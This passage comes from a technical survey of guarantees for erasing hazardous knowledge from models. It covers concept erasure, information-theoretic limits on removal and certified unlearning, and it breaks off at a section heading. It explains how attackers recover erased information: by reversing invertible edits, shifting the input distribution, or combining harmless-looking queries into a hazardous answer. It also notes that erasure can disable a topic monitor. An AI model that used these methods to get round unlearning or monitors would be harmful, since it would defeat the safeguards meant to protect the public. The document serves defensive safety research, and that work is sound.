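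(1 + Δ)/2, where Δ = ½ ∫ |p₀(z) − p₁(z)| dz

Δ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If Δ is 0.1, no reader can be right more than 55% of the time, but one input in ten could still reveal S with certainty.

Δ is hard to calculate because nobody knows p₀ and p₁ for an ordinary network. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) uses encoders called normalizing flows, which are invertible and have a formula for how they stretch or compress space. A developer who knows the density of the inputs can therefore calculate the exact density of Z. The method trains a separate flow for each value of S so that the two output distributions overlap.

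The bound is only as good as the estimate of the input density. In the paper's experiments, bounds calculated from the estimated distributions also held for real data, but the proof does not guarantee this. The density of all the text people might send a language model would be much harder to estimate. The method also requires the value of S for each input to choose the right flow. A lender may know an applicant's sex, but a developer would have to know the answer to every hazardous question a user might ask.

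*FARE* (2022) avoids the density estimate by using a decision tree as its encoder. The tree sorts inputs into a limited number of cells and gives every input in a cell the same representation, so a reader can make only one prediction per cell. The developer counts how often each value of S falls into each cell on new data and uses the counts to calculate a bound on Δ that holds with high probability. This bound also limits how differently any later classifier can treat the two groups.

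An upper bound is possible here because representations repeat. A secret table, which prevents such a bound when every representation is different, would show up in the counts. With 50 cells and 10,000 new examples for each value of S, a standard statistical inequality shows that the error in the estimate of Δ is below 0.09 with 95% confidence.

But 50 cells can convey at most 5.6 bits about the input. A million cells would convey up to 20 bits, but the same inequality would then require about 180 million examples for each value of S. Collecting that many is impractical for most hazardous topics, and 20 bits is still very little compared with the thousands of numbers a language model uses to represent each token. *FARE* reports tight bounds on several fairness datasets, with accuracy similar to that of methods without guarantees, but the same restriction would remove most of a general-purpose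 language model's usefulness.

### Why hazardous answers are harder than demographic labels

Fairness datasets label each record with a variable that differs from person to person, but a single hazardous fact, such as the reagent missing from a protocol, is the same whatever the user types. If S is such a fact, it has zero entropy and every representation guards it. The same is true of the World Health Organization's founding date in a single set of weights.

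A developer could make S vary by pooling many multiple-choice questions and letting S be the letter of the correct answer. However, an edit that removes the letter would also interfere with harmless multiple-choice questions, and the model might still give the answer in words. S could instead be a label marking each text as hazardous or harmless. Erasing that label hides what the text is about but can leave the facts in place, and it might disable a monitor that relies on recognising the topic.

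#### The reader with an answer key

Pooling questions also creates a problem for guarantees against every reader, because the class of all functions includes one with every correct answer built in. Like a PARS probe that has memorised the forget text, this reader can answer correctly whenever Z identifies the question, so Z would have to hide the questions as well. A guarantee against a larger class is always better when the information to remove is gender, but for hazardous answers the largest class counts answers built into the reader as leaks from the model.

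A conditional version of usable information fits this case better. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes it as the information that is usable beyond some other variable. If Q is the text of the question,

I_V(Z→S|Q) = H_V(S|Q) − H_V(S|Q,Z)

This quantity measures how much the activations help a reader that already has the question. If V contains every function, the quantity is zero, because the question determines the answer. If the readers in V do not know the subject, it measures what the model contributes. None of the erasure methods described here minimises this quantity, and a developer would still have to decide how much the readers in V may know.

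#### Other layers and other inputs

Each guarantee applies to the representation that the developer edited. If that representation were independent of S, any later layers that depended on it alone would be safe too. But a language model computes a representation for every token, and later layers combine them. Simai and colleagues chose to edit the final layer because, after an edit to an earlier layer, later processing of unedited tokens partly reverses it. A guarantee for the later layers would have to cover all tokens together, because S could be split between them as in the one-time pad, where each part is independent of S but the parts together reveal it.

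Running a language model on erased representations is also harder than training a classifier on them. When Simai and colleagues replaced the final activations of Qwen2.5-7B with their decoder's output to make its text less toxic, the model no longer produced usable text. They got better results by adding a correction to the original activations, but because this method keeps those activations, the theorem about Z′ no longer applies to the representation the model uses.

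The proofs also depend on the distribution of inputs, which an attacker can change. In the product example, S equals x₂ whenever x₁ is +1. An attacker who sends only such inputs can therefore read S with a linear reader, even though Z guarded S against linear readers on the original inputs. Even full independence can fail this way. If the developer keeps only x₁, the result is independent of S on the original inputs, but an attacker who sends only inputs with x₂ = +1 can read S directly from x₁. For a language model, the attacker might rephrase a question, translate it or add context absent from the developer's data.

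#### Attackers with the weights

An attacker who has the weights can read an earlier layer that the developer did not edit. If the edit is a separate component, the attacker can also remove it. Gaintseva and colleagues note that developers can build affine edits into the model's weights, which leaves no separate component to remove, but the earlier layers may still contain the information.

Some edits can be undone from the edited activations alone. Simai and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, with prompt toxicity as S. Fresh probes predicted toxicity with 86.8% accuracy from the original activations and 71.3% after an edit called MiMiC, which matches the average and covariance of the two groups. MiMiC is invertible, and reversing it raised accuracy to 84.9%. The researchers' own edit compresses the activations to 512 numbers and cannot be reversed in this way, so accuracy stayed at 77.1%.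 That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, although a prompt's topic alone predicts its toxicity with 71.4% accuracy.

LEACE and density matching are not invertible either, because they remove whole dimensions. Removing them protects the edited activations only while the rest of the model stays the same. All of these proofs cover only a fixed network for computing Z, so they place no limit on what an attacker can recover by training that network further.

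## What complete removal costs when harmful and useful knowledge overlap

Replacing a representation Z with random numbers would make it independent of the harmful variable S, but it would also make the model useless. A guarantee of removal is worth having only if Z keeps information about the useful variable Y. When Y and S are related, any method that removes all information about S must also remove some information about Y.

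### The limit

The information that Z contains about Y and S together is the same whichever variable comes first in the count:

I(Y;Z) + I(S;Z|Y) = I(S;Z) + I(Y;Z|S)

The term I(S;Z|Y) is never negative, and I(Y;Z|S) cannot exceed H(Y|S), the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows S. Therefore

I(Y;Z) ≤ H(Y|S) + I(S;Z)

Complete removal makes the last term zero, so at most H(Y|S) bits about Y remain. Retaining more leaks at least one bit about S for every extra bit about Y.

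Suppose Y and S are fair bits that agree 90% of the time. Y could be the answer to a yes-or-no question in medicine, and S the answer to a related hazardous question. H(Y|S) is then H₂(0.1), or about 0.47 bits, so complete removal destroys more than half of the 1 bit of information about Y.

The true loss is larger, because reaching 0.47 bits would also require I(S;Z|Y) to be zero. The best possible representation shows Y whenever Y and S disagree and in one in nine of the cases where they agree, and is otherwise blank. For either value of S, Z is then 0 in 10% of cases, 1 in 10% and blank in 80%, so it is independent of S and gives 0.2 bits about Y. No representation can do better, because Z can determine Y without revealing S only where Y would be the same for both values of S. This can happen at most 20% of the time, since Y is 1 in 10% of cases for one value of S and 90% for the other.

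| How often Y and S agree | Upper limit from the formula | Most that can survive | Highest accuracy on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| 60% | 0.97 bits | 0.8 bits | 90% |
| 75% | 0.81 bits | 0.5 bits | 75% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.2 bits | 60% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.02 bits | 51% |

The last column follows from a bound that Parikh and colleagues use. If a prediction is independent of S, its error rates for the two values of S add up to at least the difference between those two groups in how often Y is 1. Here that difference is 0.8, so the two error rates average at least 40%. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) describes more generally which combinations of accuracy and independence are achievable. Its results are exact if Y is a number and give bounds if Y is a category.

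The encoder also needs S for every input to produce the best representation. *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) proves that, for two related binary variables, an encoder given only Y can preserve no information about Y if Z must be independent of S. *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (2017) extends this result to jointly Gaussian variables and shows that an encoder given both Y and S can preserve some information about Y.

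According to *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017), an encoder that sees only Y can usually release some information with as small a leak as desired by pooling enough records. But this information is not useful. In the 90% example, the encoder could release only whether the number of ones among twenty Y bits is odd, which few people would want to know. This gives a full bit about the pool and leaks about 0.0001 bits about the S values.

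### How much of a representation can survive

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much of the whole original representation X an eraser can keep when it has no particular Y in mind. If Z is computed from X alone and is independent of S, then

I(X;Z) ≤ H(X|S)

An eraser can reach this limit only if X can be reconstructed exactly from Z and S. The paper assumes that X has finitely many possible values, more than S has, and that each value of X occurs with only one value of S. Under these assumptions, an eraser can always keep some information about X, but it can reach the limit only if the groups defined by S have the same list of probabilities for their X values, possibly in a different order.

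For example, suppose X has four equally likely values: x₁ and x₂ when S = 0, and x₃ and x₄ when S = 1. An eraser can map x₁ and x₃ to one output, and x₂ and x₄ to another. The output is independent of S and keeps 1 of the 2 bits in X, which equals H(X|S).

If the two values have probabilities of 70% and 30% in one group but 50% each in the other, the distributions no longer match. The eraser can still produce two equally likely outputs for both groups by randomly splitting the 70% value between the two outputs. This keeps the output Z independent of the group S, but one output now mixes two values from the same group, which loses some information. Finding the split that loses the least is computationally hard in general, and the paper uses an approximation.

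An eraser that is allowed to leak a little information about S can keep more information about X. In the four-value example, keeping 1.5 bits about X requires leaking at least 0.5 bits about S, and leaking 0.75 bits is always enough.

The limit applies to the number of bits kept, regardless of their use. Suppose x₁ and x₃ mean Y = 0, and x₂ and x₄ mean Y = 1. The eraser above keeps Y perfectly. Another eraser could pair x₁ with x₄ and x₂ with x₃. Its output would also keep 1 bit and be independent of S, but would reveal nothing about Y. A developer who wants to keep medical knowledge has to include it in the objective, because keeping many bits does not ensure that the right information survives.

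The assumption of finite support (a finite list of possible values) is reasonable for the paper's example of English word embeddings, where the eraser can work from a list of words. It is much less helpful for a language model, because the number of possible prompts is finite but enormous and nearly every long prompt is new, so nobody can estimate the probability of each representation. If X is continuous, H(X|S) is usually infinite and the limit imposes no constraint.

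On artificial data with matching groups, the paper's erasers reached the limit. LEACE kept much of X but leaked S, while two nonlinear methods removed S but lost much of X. The researchers also removed information about religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments. They had to estimate the probabilities from samples in that test, so the proof of perfect erasure did not apply exactly.

### The measured cost

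Akbari and colleagues measured the cost at each stage of erasure with Obliviator, their iterative method for nonlinear erasure. In one experiment they removed race from representations of tweets and tested how well a classifier could still predict sentiment. They also varied the overlap. In the 80% split, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English, which served as the label for race. The table gives sentiment accuracy as race became harder to predict:

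| Split | Before erasure | Race accuracy 75% | Race accuracy 65% | Race accuracy 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Without overlap, removing race information lowered task accuracy by less than one percentage point. With the 80% split, it lowered task accuracy by almost 15 points, and most of that drop came after the accuracy of predicting race had fallen to 75%. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to skewed samples, which bias the estimate of how strongly race and the representation depend on each other. The limit on I(Y;Z) predicts the same pattern even with perfect estimates, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

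Some of the lost accuracy comes from how a model represents its knowledge. Removing gender from BERT's representations of biographies substantially reduced accuracy in predicting profession. With representations from the larger DeepSeek-LLM-7B, Obliviator removed gender with only a mild loss when it had the profession labels. Gender and profession overlapped equally in both cases because the biographies were the same, so BERT's loss was larger than the overlap required.

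Removal can also damage the rest of a representation unevenly. Parikh and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, after dropping half the positive cases from the group that had fewer of them. They used Fair Normalizing Flows to make the representations nearly independent of the demographic attribute. The gap between the groups' error rates widened on four of the seven tasks. On a Dutch dataset, it grew from 0.05 to 0.31, while the score for ranking positive cases above negative ones fell from 0.90 to 0.71.

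This happens because the two groups differ in how often Y is 1. To give both groups the same distribution of representations, the encoder has to treat similar people from different groups differently. The bound applies only to the sum of the two groups' error rates, so one group may have all the error it requires. Removing hazardous biology could likewise leave a model's average score almost unchanged but make the model much worse for vaccine researchers.

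### Conditional leakage

Even when Z is independent of S, it can reveal S to someone who already knows Y. In the 90% example, such a person can guess S correctly 90% of the time without seeing Z. The best representation always shows Y when Y and S disagree, so if the person sees a blank, they know that Y and S agree and can infer S with certainty. This happens in 80% of cases.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that when Y and S are related binary variables, any representation Z that is useful for predicting Y and independent of S must leak S to someone who knows Y. Suppose Z told that person nothing more about S. For each value of S, the distribution of Z would then be a mixture of its distributions for Y = 0 and Y = 1, in proportions that differ between the two values of S because Y and S are related. Since Z is independent of S, the two mixtures must be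 identical, which is possible only if Z has the same distribution for both values of Y. Z would then be useless for predicting Y. If Y and S are unrelated, a leak is still possible, as with a one-time pad, but not necessary.

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. Y was a collapsed lung, and S was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, a linear probe for tubes scored exactly 0.5, the same as guessing, on the data used to fit the eraser. But an attacker that compared only patients with the same diagnosis ranked an image with a tube above one without 77% of the time.

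Most of that 77% probably comes from nonlinear information, which LEACE is not designed to remove. A linear attacker reached 61%, which is closer to the leakage the theory predicts for linear erasure. LEACE also reduced a linear probe's score for detecting collapsed lungs from 0.91 to 0.73. A variant that removes S separately within each diagnosis kept this score at 0.87, with about the same conditional leakage.

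That variant permits disclosure of whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube. This is sensible for a hospital that has permission to share the diagnosis, but weak as a standard for hazardous knowledge. In the 90% example, Z = Y would meet the standard perfectly, yet anyone who saw Z could guess S correctly 90% of the time. A developer would have to either destroy useful knowledge or accept that it helps people guess the harmful answer. Requiring independence from S alone also protects least against an attacker who already knows ordinary biology.

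### Is hazardous knowledge a variable?

All of these results start from a joint distribution of Y and S. In fairness research, S is a demographic label stored as one column in a table, and the developer can count how often it occurs with each outcome. Hazardous biology has no such column. It is a loosely bounded collection of facts and skills, many of which medicine also uses, so H(Y|S) depends on where the developer draws the boundary. If S covers all of virology, removing it also removes much of medicine. If S covers ten exact protocols, the loss may be small, but someone could rebuild the protocols from what remains.

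If a developer represents hazardous knowledge as a list of facts, they have to protect combinations of facts as well as each individual fact. *Data Disclosure under Perfect Sample Privacy* (2019) shows that a release can be independent of every item in a dataset and still reveal something about the items jointly. For example, suppose two independent fair bits record which of two forms each of two components takes. A model that reveals only whether the forms match reveals nothing about either bit alone, but whether they match could be what an attacker needs to know.

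#### Harmful conclusions from permitted answers

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, define a hazardous concept as a set of questions, each with a set A of answers that an attacker should not learn. Their attacker never needs the model to answer a hazardous question directly. The attacker asks harmless-looking questions and combines the replies. If h is the record of questions and replies, the leakage is the average over possible records of

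Σ p(a|h) log₂(p(a|h)/p(a))

where the sum runs over the answers a in A. The attacker's belief in an answer is p(a) before the conversation and p(a|h) afterwards. Weighting by the final belief gives more importance to leaks that leave the attacker confident. A rise from 10% to 90% counts as 2.85 bits, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as only 0.03 bits, although both are ninefold.

Mutual information uses the same formula but sums over all answers, including wrong and harmless ones. Suppose an attacker initially assigns a 25% probability to each of four options. If the model's output makes them certain of the correct option, both sums are 2 bits. If it makes them certain of a wrong one, the sum over all answers is still 2 bits, but Glukhov and colleagues' sum is zero because the attacker has learned nothing dangerous.

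This definition can also count the leak of a single fixed fact, which has zero entropy, because it measures the attacker's uncertainty about the fact. But the developer has to specify which beliefs attackers might start with, and the guarantee covers only attackers with those beliefs. The set A is also hard to specify. If A contains two equally good versions of a piece of malware and the attacker already knows that both work, learning which one the model is more likely to output counts as a 1-bit leak, even though it adds no danger. To avoid this, the developer would have to group equivalent answers first.

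Glukhov and colleagues call a defence an information censorship mechanism if it keeps the worst leakage, over all attackers and questions considered, below a limit ε. One such mechanism returns the model's real reply with probability t and otherwise a safe reply, such as a blank. If a real reply could leak up to 2 bits and ε is 0.1 bits, t has to be 5%. To keep the total over ten independent questions at 0.1 bits, t would have to be 0.5%. Honest users who ask questions covered by the mechanism would also lose 95% of real replies in the first case and 99.5% in the second.

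They also prove a bound for every mechanism of this kind. Let Y be the answer an honest user wants, S the answer an attacker wants, and Z the model's reply. Then

I(Y;Z) ≤ ε + H(Y|S) + permitted information

The last term is the part of the sum that comes from answers outside A. The bound is the earlier limit with I(S;Z) split into a harmful part, which ε restricts, and a harmless part. It has to hold for every hazardous question and every attacker, so the hazardous question that overlaps most with the user's question determines how useful the model can be. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a high value does not guarantee a useful reply.

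### Removing a few decisive facts

The two-bit example makes removal look very expensive because S is as large as Y. Real medical knowledge is vastly larger than any one recipe for harm, and the limit allows for this. The reduction in the upper limit is

H(Y) − H(Y|S) = I(S;Y) ≤ H(S)

so it can never exceed the amount of information in S. Suppose S consists of twenty decisive facts, each with 1,000 equally likely possibilities. They contain about 200 bits in total. If the rest of biology is independent of these facts, a model can keep all of it and lose only the twenty facts.

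Blocking harm may require removing even less. If a plan needs all twenty facts, removing one leaves 95% of the information about S in the model, but an attacker must then guess the missing fact from 1,000 possibilities. This removal falls far short of zero information, yet it could stop someone who cannot test many options. Partial removal may therefore be a better goal than independence when a developer can identify such a fact.

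The argument works best for arbitrary facts that cannot be inferred from other knowledge, such as an exact software command. PINT's test used facts of this kind, the occupations of invented people. The argument is weaker for a laboratory condition that follows from general chemistry, because a capable model can work it out again after removal. An attacker may also look up the missing fact and supply it in the prompt, and some skills do not depend on any one fact.

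## Certified unlearning: matching a model trained without the data

In certified unlearning, the developer lists the documents to remove, and a proof compares the unlearned model with models trained on everything else. The developer doesn't have to define hazardous knowledge as a variable. The proof concerns the weights, so unlike a guarantee about edited activations, it also covers an attacker who trains the model further.

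### Nearly the same distribution of weights

Training a new model on the retain set removes the listed documents' influence completely, but for a large language model it means repeating pretraining. A certified method changes the existing weights instead. Both routes involve chance, so the proof compares distributions. Let P be the distribution of weights after unlearning, and Q the distribution the developer would get by leaving out the forget set from the start. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, define (ε, δ)-unlearning by two inequalities:

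P(E) ≤ e^ε Q(E) + δ

Q(E) ≤ e^ε P(E) + δ

Both must hold for every forget set and every set E of possible weights. E can represent the outcome of any test, such as whether an attacker gets the right answer after a day of further training.

The number ε limits how much more likely any outcome can be with the unlearned model than with a model trained without the forget set. If the retained text gives no hint about the answer to a four-choice question, an attack on the model trained without the forget set is right 25% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the same attack on the unlearned model is right at most 27.6% of the time, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. With ε = 1, the limit is 68%.

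The number δ allows rare failures of any size. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) describes it as a small probability that the strict ε guarantee fails. For example, a procedure that returns the original model unchanged one time in 100,000, and a freshly retrained model otherwise, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001.

ε and δ do not measure the quality of the resulting model. A procedure that sets every weight to zero, whether or not the training data included the forget set, achieves ε = 0 and δ = 0.

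The inequalities come from differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. Differential privacy requires training to produce nearly the same distribution of models on any two datasets that differ in one record, so a model trained this way needs no unlearning when one person withdraws a record. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the standard bound grows to kε for k records. Certified unlearning has to hide only the forget set, and it can start from a model trained in the ordinary way.

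### How many bits the weights may keep

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, connected this kind of comparison to mutual information. Let S be a fact stated in the forget set, R the retain set and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. For a fixed retain set, their result becomes

I(S;U(θ)|R) ≤ E[D(P ‖ Q)]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Q serves as the fixed reference distribution, as in the bottleneck methods, because it does not depend on S once R is fixed. The bound also holds for anything an attacker computes from the weights.

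If δ is zero, the divergence is at most ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) nats, which is 0.007 bits for ε = 0.1 and 0.67 bits for ε = 1. If δ is above zero, the divergence can be infinite, because P may produce weights that Q never does. The two inequalities are then more informative than the divergence.

Golatkar and colleagues wanted to bound the divergence for a real network. Their method adjusts the weights with a function h and then adds Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. If θ′ denotes the weights from retraining with the same random seed, the divergence is at most

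½ E[(h(θ) − θ′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(θ) − θ′)]

A developer can lower this bound by moving the weights closer to θ′ or by adding more noise in the directions where the two differ. To preserve accuracy, the method puts most of the noise on the weights that matter least for the retained data.

The bounds were far too loose to certify anything about a single answer. When the researchers removed 100 photographs of one celebrity from a small face classifier, the bound was about 3,000 nats, or 4,300 bits, and test error rose from 10.2% to 13.7%. When they removed a whole class of CIFAR-10 images, the bound exceeded 370,000 nats. The formula also contains θ′, the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary.

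### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues avoid θ′ by allowing for the worst possible starting point. Their main method works as follows:

1. If the vector of all weights is longer than C₀, shrink it to that length.
2. Compute the gradient on a batch of retained data and shrink it to length C₁ if it is longer.
3. Take a training step of size γ, with weight decay of strength λ, which pulls every weight towards zero.
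4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the noise is enough for the chosen ε and δ.
6. Fine-tune on retained data without noise to restore accuracy.

The proof compares a run that starts from the original model with one that starts from a retrained model. After step 1, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. Neither run uses the forget set again, so this gap is the only remaining trace of it. Weight decay narrows the gap, the clipped gradients can widen it by at most 2γC₁ per step, and the noise hides what remains. Step 6 cannot weaken the certificate because it uses only retained data. The developer has to keep the noise secret because the proof assumes the attacker doesn't know it.

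Earlier certificates required a convex or smooth loss, which excludes most neural networks. The certificate for noisy fine-tuning requires neither, but the networks in the main tests were tiny, with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The forget set was a random 10% of the data, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Noisy fine-tuning took 23 passes through the data to reach 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 30 for retraining.

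In another test, Koloskova and colleagues applied training and unlearning only to a three-layer network on top of ResNet-18, a larger image model. They left ResNet-18 unchanged because it had been trained only on public images, none of which were in the forget set. The method reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 10% faster than retraining. A language model whose pretraining data included the hazardous text has no comparable base that was trained without it.

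#### What survives the noise

The noisy phase can be very destructive, as the settings for one CIFAR-10 run show. Weight decay halves the weights at every step, so after 30 steps the original weights contribute less than a billionth of their starting size. The clipped gradients add at most 0.2 to the length of the weight vector, while the accumulated noise has a length of about 41. Accuracy fell to almost zero, then overtook that of retraining within about one pass of ordinary fine-tuning.

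Koloskova and colleagues take the quick recovery as a sign that some of the earlier training survived. The settings make that unlikely, and the noise may instead have produced a good starting point for new training.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, give a general reason why certified noisy fine-tuning cannot reliably preserve accuracy and also be much faster than retraining. The certificate covers every starting model, including one with random weights. Suppose noisy fine-tuning with ε = 1 misses a target accuracy 5% of the time when it starts from the trained model. From random weights, it would then miss the target at most about 14% of the time after the same number of steps, so it would also be a way to train a model from scratch.

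The noise is harder to recover from in larger networks. For the same σ, the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights, so it would be about 590 times as long for a model with 7 billion weights as for one with 20,000. Dolgova and Stich applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

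### Reducing the noise

#### One block at a time

Dolgova and Stich divide the weight space into orthogonal blocks and run noisy fine-tuning on one block at a time. The noise per coordinate stays the same, but with four blocks the noise vector at each step is only half as long. The network can adapt to each disturbance before the next one. The blocks' divergences add up, so each block gets a share of the total privacy budget.

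They also replace the worst-case distance 2C₀ with Δ, an upper bound on the actual distance between the original and retrained weights. This avoids the problem with random starting weights, because the certificate no longer covers them. When they removed one class from CIFAR-10, the method reached 83.4% test accuracy in under a minute, compared with 86.1% in 46 minutes for retraining.

The certificate is only as reliable as its value for Δ, which Dolgova and Stich estimate from ten pairs of training runs. They acknowledge that the guarantee is conditional on Δ. Even if all ten distances fall below a limit, the data are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%, far above a δ of 0.00001. Estimating Δ also requires training several models without data of the same kind as the forget set, which would be extremely expensive for a language model.

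#### Noise for one retain set

Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, reduce the noise by using a difference between unlearning and differential privacy. Differential privacy has to hide a record in any possible dataset, so developers scale its noise to the largest change that a record could cause anywhere. Unlearning compares two models that share the same retain set R. The noise therefore only has to cover the largest change that up to m extra records could cause when added to R:

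RS(R) = max over Z of ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖

Here Z is any set of at most m records, and f is the result before noise. Heinzler and colleagues call this quantity retain sensitivity.

The median shows how large the reduction in noise can be. Let R be the whole numbers from 0 to 100, whose median is 50. Adding one more number in that range moves the median by at most 0.5. But in a dataset of 51 zeros and 50 hundreds, adding another hundred moves the median from 0 to 50. Differential privacy must allow for the second dataset, so it needs 100 times as much noise as R alone would require.

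Heinzler and colleagues prove that noise with standard deviation

σ = (RS(R)/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

is enough for certified unlearning when ε is below 1. In tests with logistic regression on handwritten digits, the smaller noise gave accuracy close to retraining in settings where the usual noise left predictions almost random. The method doesn't protect the retained records, but a developer removing hazardous text has no need to hide harmless documents.

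RS(R) is difficult to compute. The proofs for regression use the curvature of a loss with a single lowest point, and no comparable formula exists for a language model. Heinzler and colleagues leave large models to future work. Other recent certificates are similarly restricted. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) replaces lost training data with a similar dataset and adds more noise the more the two differ, but it assumes a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss. In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026), the computation required depends mainly on the share of data removed and the strength of regularisation, the penalty that keeps weights small.

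### Guarantees for language models

Exact deletion has worked on a model with billions of weights, but it took almost as much compute as retraining. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that records the order of the data, the random seeds and the learning rates during training. To delete documents, the system loads a checkpoint saved before the model trained on any of them, then repeats the rest of the training with those documents blanked out. For a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, the result was bit-for-bit identical to that of a separate run without the documents.

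Deleting a random 5% of the examples took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. If m documents are scattered at random, the system has to repeat about m/(m + 1) of the training on average, which is 95% for 20 documents. The guarantee covers only training done after pretraining, because the experiment started from a finished Pythia model.

Sharding is another exact method. *SoK* (2026) describes how a developer trains separate models on separate parts of the data and retrains only those whose part contained a deleted document. This works well for a few documents. But if thousands are scattered at random over 100 parts, practically every part will contain some, so the developer will have to retrain practically every model.

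Differential privacy avoids the need to respond to each deletion request. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) presents a differentially private version of Google's Gemma language model. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the factual accuracy of text from VaultGemma and an ordinary Gemma model of similar size. VaultGemma scored 39.5% on science topics and the ordinary model 50.4%. Privacy probably accounts for some of the gap, although the models may differ in other ways. VaultGemma still reproduces many scientific facts, because differential privacy limits the influence of each record but not of a fact repeated across many records.

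*DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. It trains a language model on text protected by differential privacy and uses that model as the starting point for later unlearning, which takes about half the computation of retraining. The guarantee depends on the ε chosen for the protected text. None of these results certifies the removal of a forget set from the pretraining of an ordinary large language model.

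### Facts that survive a perfect certificate

Suppose a developer did have a perfect certificate, with ε = 0 and δ = 0. The unlearned model would then follow exactly the same distribution as a model trained on the retain set. But a model can learn a hazardous fact from the retain set too. The information in the weights satisfies

I(S;U(θ)) ≤ I(S;R) + I(S;U(θ)|R)

The certificate makes the last term zero. The other term, I(S;R), measures how much the retained text reveals about the fact, and it can be as large as H(S), the whole uncertainty about the fact. One unlisted paper that states the missing step of a protocol is enough for it to reach H(S). The retained text can also reveal the fact without stating it directly, as the example of the World Health Organization's 75th anniversary showed.

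Models generalise from similar examples. In Golatkar and colleagues' experiment, a network retrained without 100 CIFAR-10 images still classified about 81% of them correctly. A certified method should reproduce this result, because it is designed to match the retrained network. This is acceptable for a privacy request, since the person's images no longer influence the model, but after removal of hazardous knowledge it could mean that the model still answers four out of five questions.

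If the model never trained on the listed documents, its original weights already satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0, so the certificate is perfect even though the developer has done nothing. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that this may happen in practice, because researchers often don't know what a language model's pretraining data contained.

A certificate would be much more useful if it compared the unlearned model with one trained without any examples of the hazardous concept, but the developer would need to find them all. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods for removing specified data failed badly when researchers had identified only some of the corrupted examples.

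The certificate also assumes that the attacker sees only the unlearned model. Heinzler and colleagues note that someone with both the old and new versions can compare them to recover information about the deleted data. This is a serious limitation for open-weight models because their old versions stay in circulation.

### From one document to 24,453

Even for the listed documents, a guarantee per document can become meaningless for a large forget set. The biology forget corpus of the WMDP project contains 24,453 documents. Suppose a language model has a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 0.1 for each document. For k documents, the guarantee becomes

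ε_k = 0.1k

because each additional document can multiply the ratio between the two probabilities by another e^0.1. The table shows what this permits when someone has to guess whether a model trained on all k documents or none of them, with both equally likely and δ = 0.

| Documents | Total ε | Highest accuracy the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% |
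| 24,453 | 2,445 | 100%, to more than a thousand decimal places |

For the whole corpus, the theorem allows an outcome to be about 10^1062 times as likely with the documents as without them. It therefore no longer rules out that the model reveals their content, though this doesn't show that the model does.

A nonzero δ grows even faster. Koloskova and colleagues quote the standard formula, k·e^(kε)·δ for k documents. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 per document, this exceeds 1 for 73 or more documents. Both inequalities then hold for any two models, because no probability can exceed 1.

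To get a total ε of 0.1 for the corpus, the developer would need an ε of about 0.000004 per document. The noise would have to be at least 24,453 times as large, because it grows in proportion to 1/ε. In a much smaller case, CIFAR-100, Koloskova and colleagues found that the noise from training with differential privacy kept accuracy at or below 20%, even with a weak target of ε = 50 for the whole forget set. Noisy fine-tuning reached 60% with ε = 1.

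### Certifying the whole set at once

A certificate for the whole forget set avoids this multiplication. In noisy fine-tuning, the required noise depends on the clipping lengths, the learning rate and the number of steps, but not on how many documents the developer removes. Koloskova and colleagues covered all 5,000 deleted CIFAR-10 images with a single ε of 1. In principle, a developer could cover all 24,453 biology documents with a single ε of 0.1.

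This requires ten times as much noise per weight as ε = 1, and the noise at ε = 1 already destroyed most of what the small networks had learned. A language model would then need extensive training on the retain set to recover its general abilities. If that training took nearly as much compute as the original pretraining, the developer could instead retrain without the documents and get ε = 0.

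## Recovery of unlearned knowledge by probing and further training

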